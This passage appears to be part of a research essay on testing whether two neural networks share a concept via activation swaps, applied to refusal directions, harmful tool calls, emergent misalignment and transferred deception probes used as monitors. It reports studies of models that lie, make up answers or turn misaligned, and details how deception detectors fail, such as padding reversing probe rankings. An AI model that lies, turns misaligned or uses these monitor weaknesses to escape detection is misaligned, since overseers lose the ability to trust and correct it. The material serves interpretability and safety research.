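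These counts overstate the problem for our question, because Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible even if they propose the same algorithm in different places, and a network can store one variable twice. *Discovering Functionally Sufficient Projections with Functional Component Analysis* found several orthogonal directions in small networks that could each produce the same behaviour. Two such directions could well be the same concept. Successfully swapping one of them shows that it is sufficient for the behaviour, but not that the network needs it.

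Both algorithms passed, which is more worrying because their variables have different meanings. But XOR is an unusually easy test, because many hypotheses make the same predictions when there are only four basic inputs and two possible outputs. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. They acknowledge that the problem might not arise in large language models, but argue that someone would have to show this.

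They also question whether we need a unique explanation. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If we only want to predict and control a network, several explanations may be equally good. That reply is less helpful when we disagree about which concept a feature stands for. If a feature passes the swap test both as "at least one input is true" and as "only the first input is true", we can't tell from the swaps which it is, or use them to match it to a feature in another network.

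### The choice of inputs and outputs

Whether two features count as interchangeable depends on the inputs and predictions we choose and on how we score the output. For example, Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction appeared to have a substantial effect by a graded score but almost none by IIA.

Whether two features are interchangeable depends on the inputs and predictions we choose for the test, but once those are fixed, whether the swaps succeed is an objective fact. A successful swap misleads when we test a narrow claim and report a broader one. For example, swaps might show that two features are interchangeable in English sentences with 50 common names. To claim that both features stand for the recipient, we would also need to test sentences with rare names, pronouns and other verbs of giving.

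Geiger and colleagues explain why we can't avoid this by specifying the whole task in advance. We see only a small sample of what a system does, tasks such as summarising text have no precise boundary, and we may care how the system will behave after further training. No set of swaps covers all of that, and a rival concept nobody thought of could still pass every test.

### When A matches B and B matches C

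If A is the same concept as B, and B is the same concept as C, then A must be the same concept as C. Exact matches have this property. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) relies on the fact that exact translations can be chained to carry an abstraction over to a different description of the same network. Scores below 100% don't have it. Suppose we count two features as the same concept if at least 90% of swaps succeed:

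| Pair | Swaps that succeed | Same concept? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 92% | yes |
| B and C | 91% | yes |
| A and C | 84% | no |

Swaps between A and B fail 8% of the time, and swaps between B and C fail 9% of the time. If these failures occur on different inputs, swaps between A and C can fail 17% of the time. Longer chains fail more often. With five links that each succeed 92% of the time and fail independently, only about 66% of swaps would succeed across the whole chain. In practice, the failure rate between A and C could be higher or lower than such a calculation suggests, because researchers would normally train a new alignment map for that pair.

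If we change the threshold, the same problem appears in other features. If we instead require every pair in a group to pass, B belongs to one group with A and another with C, so we can't say which group represents B's concept. Comparing every model with one reference model doesn't help either, because if B is in the reference model, A and C both match B but still don't match each other.

Some swaps fail because of the test, not the features. If swapping each feature with itself succeeds only 93% of the time, then 92% between A and B is about as good as it could be, while 84% between A and C suggests a real difference. We can then say that B is close to both without saying that all three are identical. This works well for reporting results, but it measures how similar the features are instead of answering whether they are the same.

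### What a convincing swap needs

Each of these objections, except for transitivity, suggests a way to make the test harder to pass by accident:

| Condition | How to meet it | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A simple map | Use a linear map and swap as few dimensions as possible | A map that supplies the answers itself |
| Held-out contexts | Test on words, topics or tasks that played no part in fitting the map | Lookup tables and features that agree only on familiar inputs |
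| Both directions | Swap F into G and G into F, and report the lower score next to the scores for swapping each feature with itself | A feature that holds only part of what the other holds |
| Natural states | Compare swapped activations with natural ones that have the same values, and check for units that are normally inactive | Dormant directions and hidden pathways |
| Random networks | Repeat the whole procedure on untrained networks of the same design | Success that comes from the search and not from what the network learned |

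The conditions work best together. For example, a control on random networks is most informative when it uses the same held-out contexts as the main test. The size of the difference between the trained and random networks also matters. If a random network reaches 80% with some map, a score of 90% for the trained network with the same map is not very impressive.

We can't require every swap to produce a natural state, because the most informative swaps create rare or new combinations. It helps to repeat these swaps in many different contexts. If inserting "five" works with red and blue objects, in photographs and drawings, and for questions about the total and about how it compares with another group, a hidden pathway could explain the results only by producing the right answer in every case.

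If a linear map fails, one can try a more flexible map, provided the random networks get the same kind of map and the final test uses contexts not used in either search.

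## Which test should decide that two models share a safety-relevant concept?

Suppose a team wants to take a direction from one model and use it in another, either to detect deception or to make the model refuse harmful requests. Evidence that justifies one use may not justify the other. A detector only has to give the right reading on new inputs, so it can work even if nothing in the model depends on the direction it reads. A steering vector has to change what the model does, and one that does so may still be useless as a detector.

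### What each concept predicts

It is easy to say what a network should do if we change its count from two to five. For safety concepts, someone has to decide. One reasonable set of predictions is:

| Concept | What should change if we insert its value from another run | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | Whether the model rates the request as harmful, and usually whether it refuses | The topic of the request |
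| Refusal | Whether the model declines | Its rating of the request |
| Deception | The model gives a plausible false answer to a question it can answer | Its internal record of the true answer |
| Misalignment | The model's advice and stated goals on many unrelated topics | Its knowledge and fluency |

The usual way of finding a "refusal direction" can't separate harmfulness from refusal. Researchers subtract a model's average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones:

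r = mean(h on harmful prompts) − mean(h on harmless prompts)

A well-trained model both recognises the harm and prepares to refuse, so r probably contains some of each. *Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 finding by Zheng and colleagues that models encode whether a request is harmful independently of whether they refuse it. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model that can call tools, such as a function that filters job applicants, can also decline in its text and still propose the harmful call.

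Using the same method to find a direction in several models doesn't show that the directions represent the same concept. Abu Shairah and colleagues strengthened each model's own safety direction through a small change to its weights. All nine models with ordinary safety training then refused a larger share of harmful requests, with Yi-6B-Chat rising from 81.3% to 99.5%. Each model has a direction with this effect, but the researchers didn't transfer anything between models, so the direction could mostly represent harmfulness in one model and refusal in another.

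### One refusal direction for many languages

For *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages. They found that, within each model, a refusal direction extracted from English prompts also controlled refusal in the other languages. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts worked across languages too, and the directions were nearly parallel.

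Yet the models often failed to separate harmful from harmless prompts in languages other than English, and in Yoruba they often answered harmful requests without any intervention. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model refuses whenever its value along the direction is above 5:

| Language | Value on harmless prompts | Value on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 8 |
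| Yoruba | 2 | 3 |

Adding 5 to the value makes the model refuse in either language, so someone using a steering test would conclude that the concept is shared. But a detector with its threshold at 5 would miss every harmful request in Yoruba. Swapping values between prompts in the two languages would reveal the problem, because the value from a harmful English prompt would make the model refuse in Yoruba, but the value from a harmful Yoruba prompt would not make it refuse in English. The two languages share the later steps that turn a high value into a refusal, but not the earlier steps that should produce the high value.

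### A failed transfer without a map

Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found a similar refusal direction in LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model that fills in masked tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The direction transferred from English to Chinese and vice versa. When they applied it in the same way to Llama 3 8B Instruct, an ordinary language model, neither the refusal rate nor the safety score changed measurably. They concluded that the direction is specific to diffusion models.

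The result only shows that the two models don't share coordinates, which we would expect of any two models trained separately. Llama 3 8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so an unrelated direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016 with Llama's own refusal direction. Deleting the unrelated direction removes only about 0.016², or 0.02%, of the refusal direction, so the transfer would have failed even if Llama had a perfect counterpart of LLaDA's feature. SAEs fail in the same way between copies of Pythia-70M, even though the copies have the same architecture.

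A test of the concept would first fit a map between the two models on text given to both, then use it to map the refusal direction into Llama. It would compare the mapped direction with Llama's own refusal direction and with random vectors of the same length. If Llama's own direction worked and the mapped one didn't, the map might still be at fault, as when a map between two Gemma models missed the Greek direction. Failure would count against a shared concept only if it persisted across several maps and layers, and when the maps were fitted on text in which the concept varies.

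There may still be a real difference between these architectures. In LLaDA, tokens that come before the user's request also carry information about whether to refuse it, because the model processes the whole text at once. In Llama, a token's representation depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the tokens before the request can't contain this information, and a map that translates one token at a time couldn't add it.

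### Transfers with a learned map

In 2025, Oozeer and colleagues learned maps between language models for interventions such as refusal and the removal of backdoors. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) reports that one check in that work was to replace an activation with its translated version and measure how much the next-token probabilities changed. This is a sensible check of the map as a whole, but like average loss, it is a poor guide to rare concepts such as deception.

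Sudakov and colleagues learned both which layers correspond and how to translate between them, for 42 ordered pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They transferred a vector that influences refusal and a probe that detects hallucinations (false answers that a model makes up). Their map worked better than the alternatives for both. The table gives the probe's AUC on trivia questions, which is the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

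| How layers correspond | Models of similar size | Larger model read with smaller model's probe | Smaller model read with larger model's probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, varies with the input | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |
| Same relative depth | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| Weighted by CKA | 0.549 | 0.593 | 0.597 |

Choosing layers by CKA gave the worst results of all the methods tested. This version of CKA blends many layers in fixed proportions, which may partly explain the poor results. Still, the finding counts against using CKA to decide where a detector will work. Even the best of these probes is too inaccurate to serve as a monitor.

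### From language models to image generators

Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, transferred a safety direction from language models to text-to-image generators. They used 1,000 pairs of prompts that differ in one unsafe attribute, such as a man lying still on a pavement and a bloodied corpse in the same place. The direction was the average difference between the activations for the safe and unsafe prompts. They fitted the maps between models on about 27,000 harmless texts, so no unsafe examples were needed for the image generators. They then added the transferred direction to the activations of each generator's text encoder, the part that processes the prompt.

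This table gives the percentage of pictures that automatic detectors flagged as unsafe, for 4,703 prompts chosen to elicit unsafe ones. The source model for the last two rows was Llama 3.1 8B.

| Vector added | Flux1-Schnell | Flux1-Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 28.6 | 38.4 | 30.4 |
| Random | 28.1 | 29.9 | 22.2 | 17.1 |
| Generator's own direction | 8.5 | 9.6 | 16.3 | 9.1 |
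| Carried by a general linear map | 11.0 | 12.4 | 17.1 | 10.5 |
| Carried by a rotation | 3.8 | 3.5 | 8.7 | 0.2 |

The Flux results are good evidence of a shared feature. Random vectors hardly changed the rate of unsafe pictures, while the direction transferred by the linear map reduced it nearly as much as the generator's own direction. In Qwen-Image and Z-Image, however, a random vector removed more than 40% of the unsafe pictures, so some of the improvement there must come from disrupting the prompt.

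A measure of how well pictures match their captions helps to separate the two effects. In Z-Image, it was 0.319 without steering, 0.274 with the random vector, 0.287 with the linear map and 0.249 with the rotation. The linear map therefore prevented more unsafe pictures than the random vector while doing less damage. The rotation achieved the best figure in the table, 0.2%, partly because its pictures did not follow the prompt, as they matched their captions even less well than those made with the random vector.

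Two things limit what the experiment can show about shared concepts. The text encoders in Qwen-Image and Z-Image both belong to the Qwen family, so the direction moved between two related text encoders, and the parts that generate the image might represent harm quite differently. The prompt pairs may also have picked out "graphic content" more than "harm". Poppi and colleagues balanced safety and quality better by using a separate direction for each category of unsafe content, at least when they told the system which category each prompt belonged to. This suggests that "safety" here covers several concepts.

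### Harmful tool calls

Bonás and colleagues estimated a direction from what models did, not from how harmful the prompts were. They ran each prompt four times and recorded the share z of responses with a harmful tool call. Within each language, the direction is proportional to

(1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄) hᵢ

where hᵢ is the activation just before the response to prompt i, z̄ is the average share and N is the number of prompts. Prompts that led to more harmful calls than average pull the direction towards their activations, and the others push it away. The researchers added up the results for five languages and used maps fitted on harmless prompts to carry the direction from smaller to larger models.

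Steering against the carried direction reduced the rate of harmful calls by 35.15 percentage points in Llama 3.1 70B and 7.65 points in Ministral 3 14B. Random directions changed the rates in the larger models by at most 1.63 points. The steered models did about as well as before on ordinary tool-use tasks. This would be a convincing transfer by the standards of existing studies.

A stricter control casts doubt on it. The researchers also built directions after shuffling the labels, so that the shares no longer matched the prompts. When they steered Llama 3.1 70B towards harmful calls instead of away from them, the carried direction raised the rate by 27.5 points and the shuffled one by 46.5. The shuffled direction can't have picked out harmful behaviour from the labels. Perhaps any weighted average of activations from these prompts contains something like "call a tool". Random vectors don't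 test for this, because they don't come from the model's activations on such prompts.

The measured reduction in Llama 3.1 70B also varied from 12.38 to 38.62 points, depending on which AI model judged the calls.

Their comparison of languages again shows that the angle between directions is a poor predictor of their effects. Ministral 3 8B had the most closely aligned directions across languages, with an average cosine of 0.90, but the smallest effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, a direction from one language reduced harmful calls by 44.41 points in the same language but by only 19.98 points in others. A yes-or-no answer about whether the languages share the concept would hide this difference.

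### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make it misaligned on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from each of several models fine-tuned on different datasets. The cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8, which suggests that different kinds of bad training data lead to one shared direction.

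*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports a counterexample using two copies of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, one trained on insecure code and the other on bad medical advice. Removing the medical model's own direction made it less misaligned, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. Because both copies started from the same weights, their coordinates should still largely agree, so this failure is much stronger evidence against a shared direction than the failed transfer from LLaDA to Llama. It doesn't rule out a shared concept, since the code model's direction may also contain something about code.

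Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, compared three fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They ranked each copy's attention heads by their contribution to misalignment and found three heads that were in the top five for all three copies. Replacing the outputs of a copy's top five heads with those of the original model reduced misaligned answers considerably:

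| Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% |

They also moved the shared heads' activations between the copies, which is closer to an interchange test. The effects were partially interchangeable, but they measured which of two fixed responses a copy preferred, not what it wrote freely. This supports a shared mechanism in copies of one small model, but it isn't evidence about other model families.

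The evidence for shared concepts is weaker across model families. Random directions worked about as well as Syed's mapped misalignment direction, and Grant's swaps between toxic and nontoxic models didn't isolate toxicity. Narrow fine-tuning can make both Qwen and Llama models misaligned, but models that behave similarly after similar training may still have different internal features.

### A direction that reads but does not steer

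Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The model made up an answer about 70% of the time. Yet from layer 5 onwards, a probe distinguished questions about real things from questions about invented ones with an AUC of 1.000. The model also distinguished obscure real things from well-known ones, so the probe was probably not just reacting to odd names.

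The difference between the average activations for invented and real things was also a perfect detector. When the researchers added it to the model's activations, the model refused less often and made up more answers. A direction that promotes words such as "cannot" was better at causing refusals, but it was a poor detector, with an AUC of about 0.7. Its cosines with two directions that detected well were only 0.12 and −0.06.

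The small cosines don't explain the difference, because the cosine between the two detecting directions was also only 0.11. Not all concepts behave this way. A single direction both detected and controlled whether the model wrapped its answer in code formatting.

A monitor for invented answers should use the detecting direction, even though the model barely uses it. Making the model refuse requires a different direction. We should also compare what a transferred direction does in the new model with what it does in the original. If Gemma's detecting direction failed to steer another model, that wouldn't be evidence about whether the two models share the concept, because the direction doesn't steer Gemma in the intended way either.

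### A deception probe as a test case

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained probes to tell lies from honest answers in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. To compare models without learning a map between them, he described each activation by its cosine similarity to the same model's activations on 48 neutral prompts. These 48 numbers mean roughly the same thing in every model, so a probe trained on one model's numbers can classify another's.

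When the models lied because of a role-play instruction, probes had an average AUC of 0.933 on the other models. The average was 0.821 when the method of eliciting lies also changed, from role-play to a bluffing game or the reverse. The probes must therefore pick up more than the wording of one prompt.

However, the prompts for lies were longer than the honest ones. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, probes transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2 still had an AUC of 0.87 to 0.90, but the AUC of a Qwen probe applied to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning that it ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. Phi-3 reacts unusually strongly to the padding, so Nyoma leaves open whether the original result depended on length. A detector is not safe to rely on if neutral padding can reverse its rankings.

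The deception direction also failed as a steering vector. Adding it to Qwen's activations on eight questions never produced a coherent lie. It first seemed to work on all eight because the scoring counted any answer without the correct word as a success, even nonsense. So, as in the Gemma example, only the reading results are evidence about whether the models share the concept.

They also leave open which concept the probe detects. The model was instructed to tell all of the lies, so the probe may detect that the model is playing a part. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluates eight probes on personas that contradict the facts, and points out that some "deception" probes are in effect trained to detect lies. An actor who says that the Sun orbits the Earth says something false but isn't trying to mislead anyone. A lie detector would also miss deception that uses true statements.

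Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used truth probes to test a model playing historical figures. They scaled the probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to play a figure raised the scores of that person's false beliefs by only 0.05. The model stated these beliefs but still represented them as false, so a probe that compares what the model says with what it represents as true would flag the role-play as lying.

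Emergent misalignment had a larger effect. False statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the misaligned models defended false claims 56% of the time when challenged. The same probe might then give a weaker warning about a more dangerous model, because the model comes closer to representing what it says as true. That could be correct for a monitor meant to detect lies, but it is a missed detection for one meant to detect misalignment.

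Probes retrained on the misaligned Llama model had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 with those from the original model. But the original probes measured shifts at least as large as the retrained ones did, so they could still detect this change. *Did you lie?* (2026) takes the more cautious approach of training separate detectors for every model, including each fine-tuned version. This avoids having to transfer detectors between models but requires labelled lies from each one.

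Even within one model, a detector can transfer badly to new data. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) trained detectors on one dataset and applied them to another. This worked reasonably well for Llama models, but for Qwen models, a threshold that caught 90% of lies also flagged more than 30% of truthful responses. Given 100,000 responses, 100 of them lies, such a detector would catch 90 lies and raise about 30,000 false alarms. A detector with a respectable AUC can still have this problem, because AUC doesn't depend on any particular threshold.

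### What can go wrong with each test

A false alarm here means that a test suggests a shared concept where there isn't one, and a miss means that it overlooks one.

| Criterion | Typical false alarm | Typical miss | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated activity | Both features follow the topic or prompt format, not the concept | The models represent the concept at different tokens or split it into different features | Activations from both models on the same text |
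| CKA or other geometry | The layers agree on broad topics but differ on deception, which adds little variance | The concept is shared but the rest of the layer differs | Activations from both models on the same inputs |
| Stitching | The sender separates the same classes by a different cue | Training finds a poor stitch | Both networks, and the ability to train through the receiver |
| Transferred probe | The probe reads prompt length or role-play | The map loses the direction, or the threshold no longer fits | Activations from both models, labels in the first to train the probe and in the second to check it |
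| Transferred steering vector | The vector disrupts the model or changes a related behaviour | The map is poor, the strength is wrong, or the direction only reads the concept | Activations from both models, and the ability to change the receiver's |
| Two-way swaps | A flexible map supplies the answer, or two concepts predict the same output | The model recomputes the value elsewhere, or the map is too rigid | The ability to change activations in both models, labelled inputs and a prediction for each swap |

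For monitoring, the most relevant test is a transferred probe, checked on labelled examples from the receiving model, and a causal test is not essential. The examples should include kinds of deception the probe was not trained on, as well as honest answers of the same length and format as the deceptive ones. The team should fix the threshold before the final test and report false alarms at that threshold.

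A causal test may still be worth running. A feature that the model has to use in order to deceive is more likely to persist in new situations or after further training than one that merely accompanies deception in the test data. But even a causal feature can fail to indicate deception, because the model may have another way to produce the same behaviour. Refusal, for instance, seems to depend on several directions that can vary independently.

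For steering, the test should measure the vector's effect on the receiving model, using that model's own direction, random vectors and shuffled labels as comparisons. It should also check that steering doesn't change other things, such as the topic of the answer or the model's performance on ordinary tasks. If the only aim is to reduce harmful output, a vector that does so reliably and with little damage is useful whether or not it represents the same concept in both models.

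Showing that two models share a safety-relevant concept requires two-way swaps that meet the conditions set out earlier, including simple maps and held-out contexts. To test harmfulness, for example, we could take its value from one model's run on a request for help with fraud and insert it into another model's run on a question about gardening. If asked, the second model should then rate the question as harmful but still identify its topic as gardening. The reverse swap should make the first model rate the fraud request as harmless but still identify its topic as fraud. Making both models refuse with a steering vector is a much easier test to pass, because the vector could cause refusal without carrying any information about harm.
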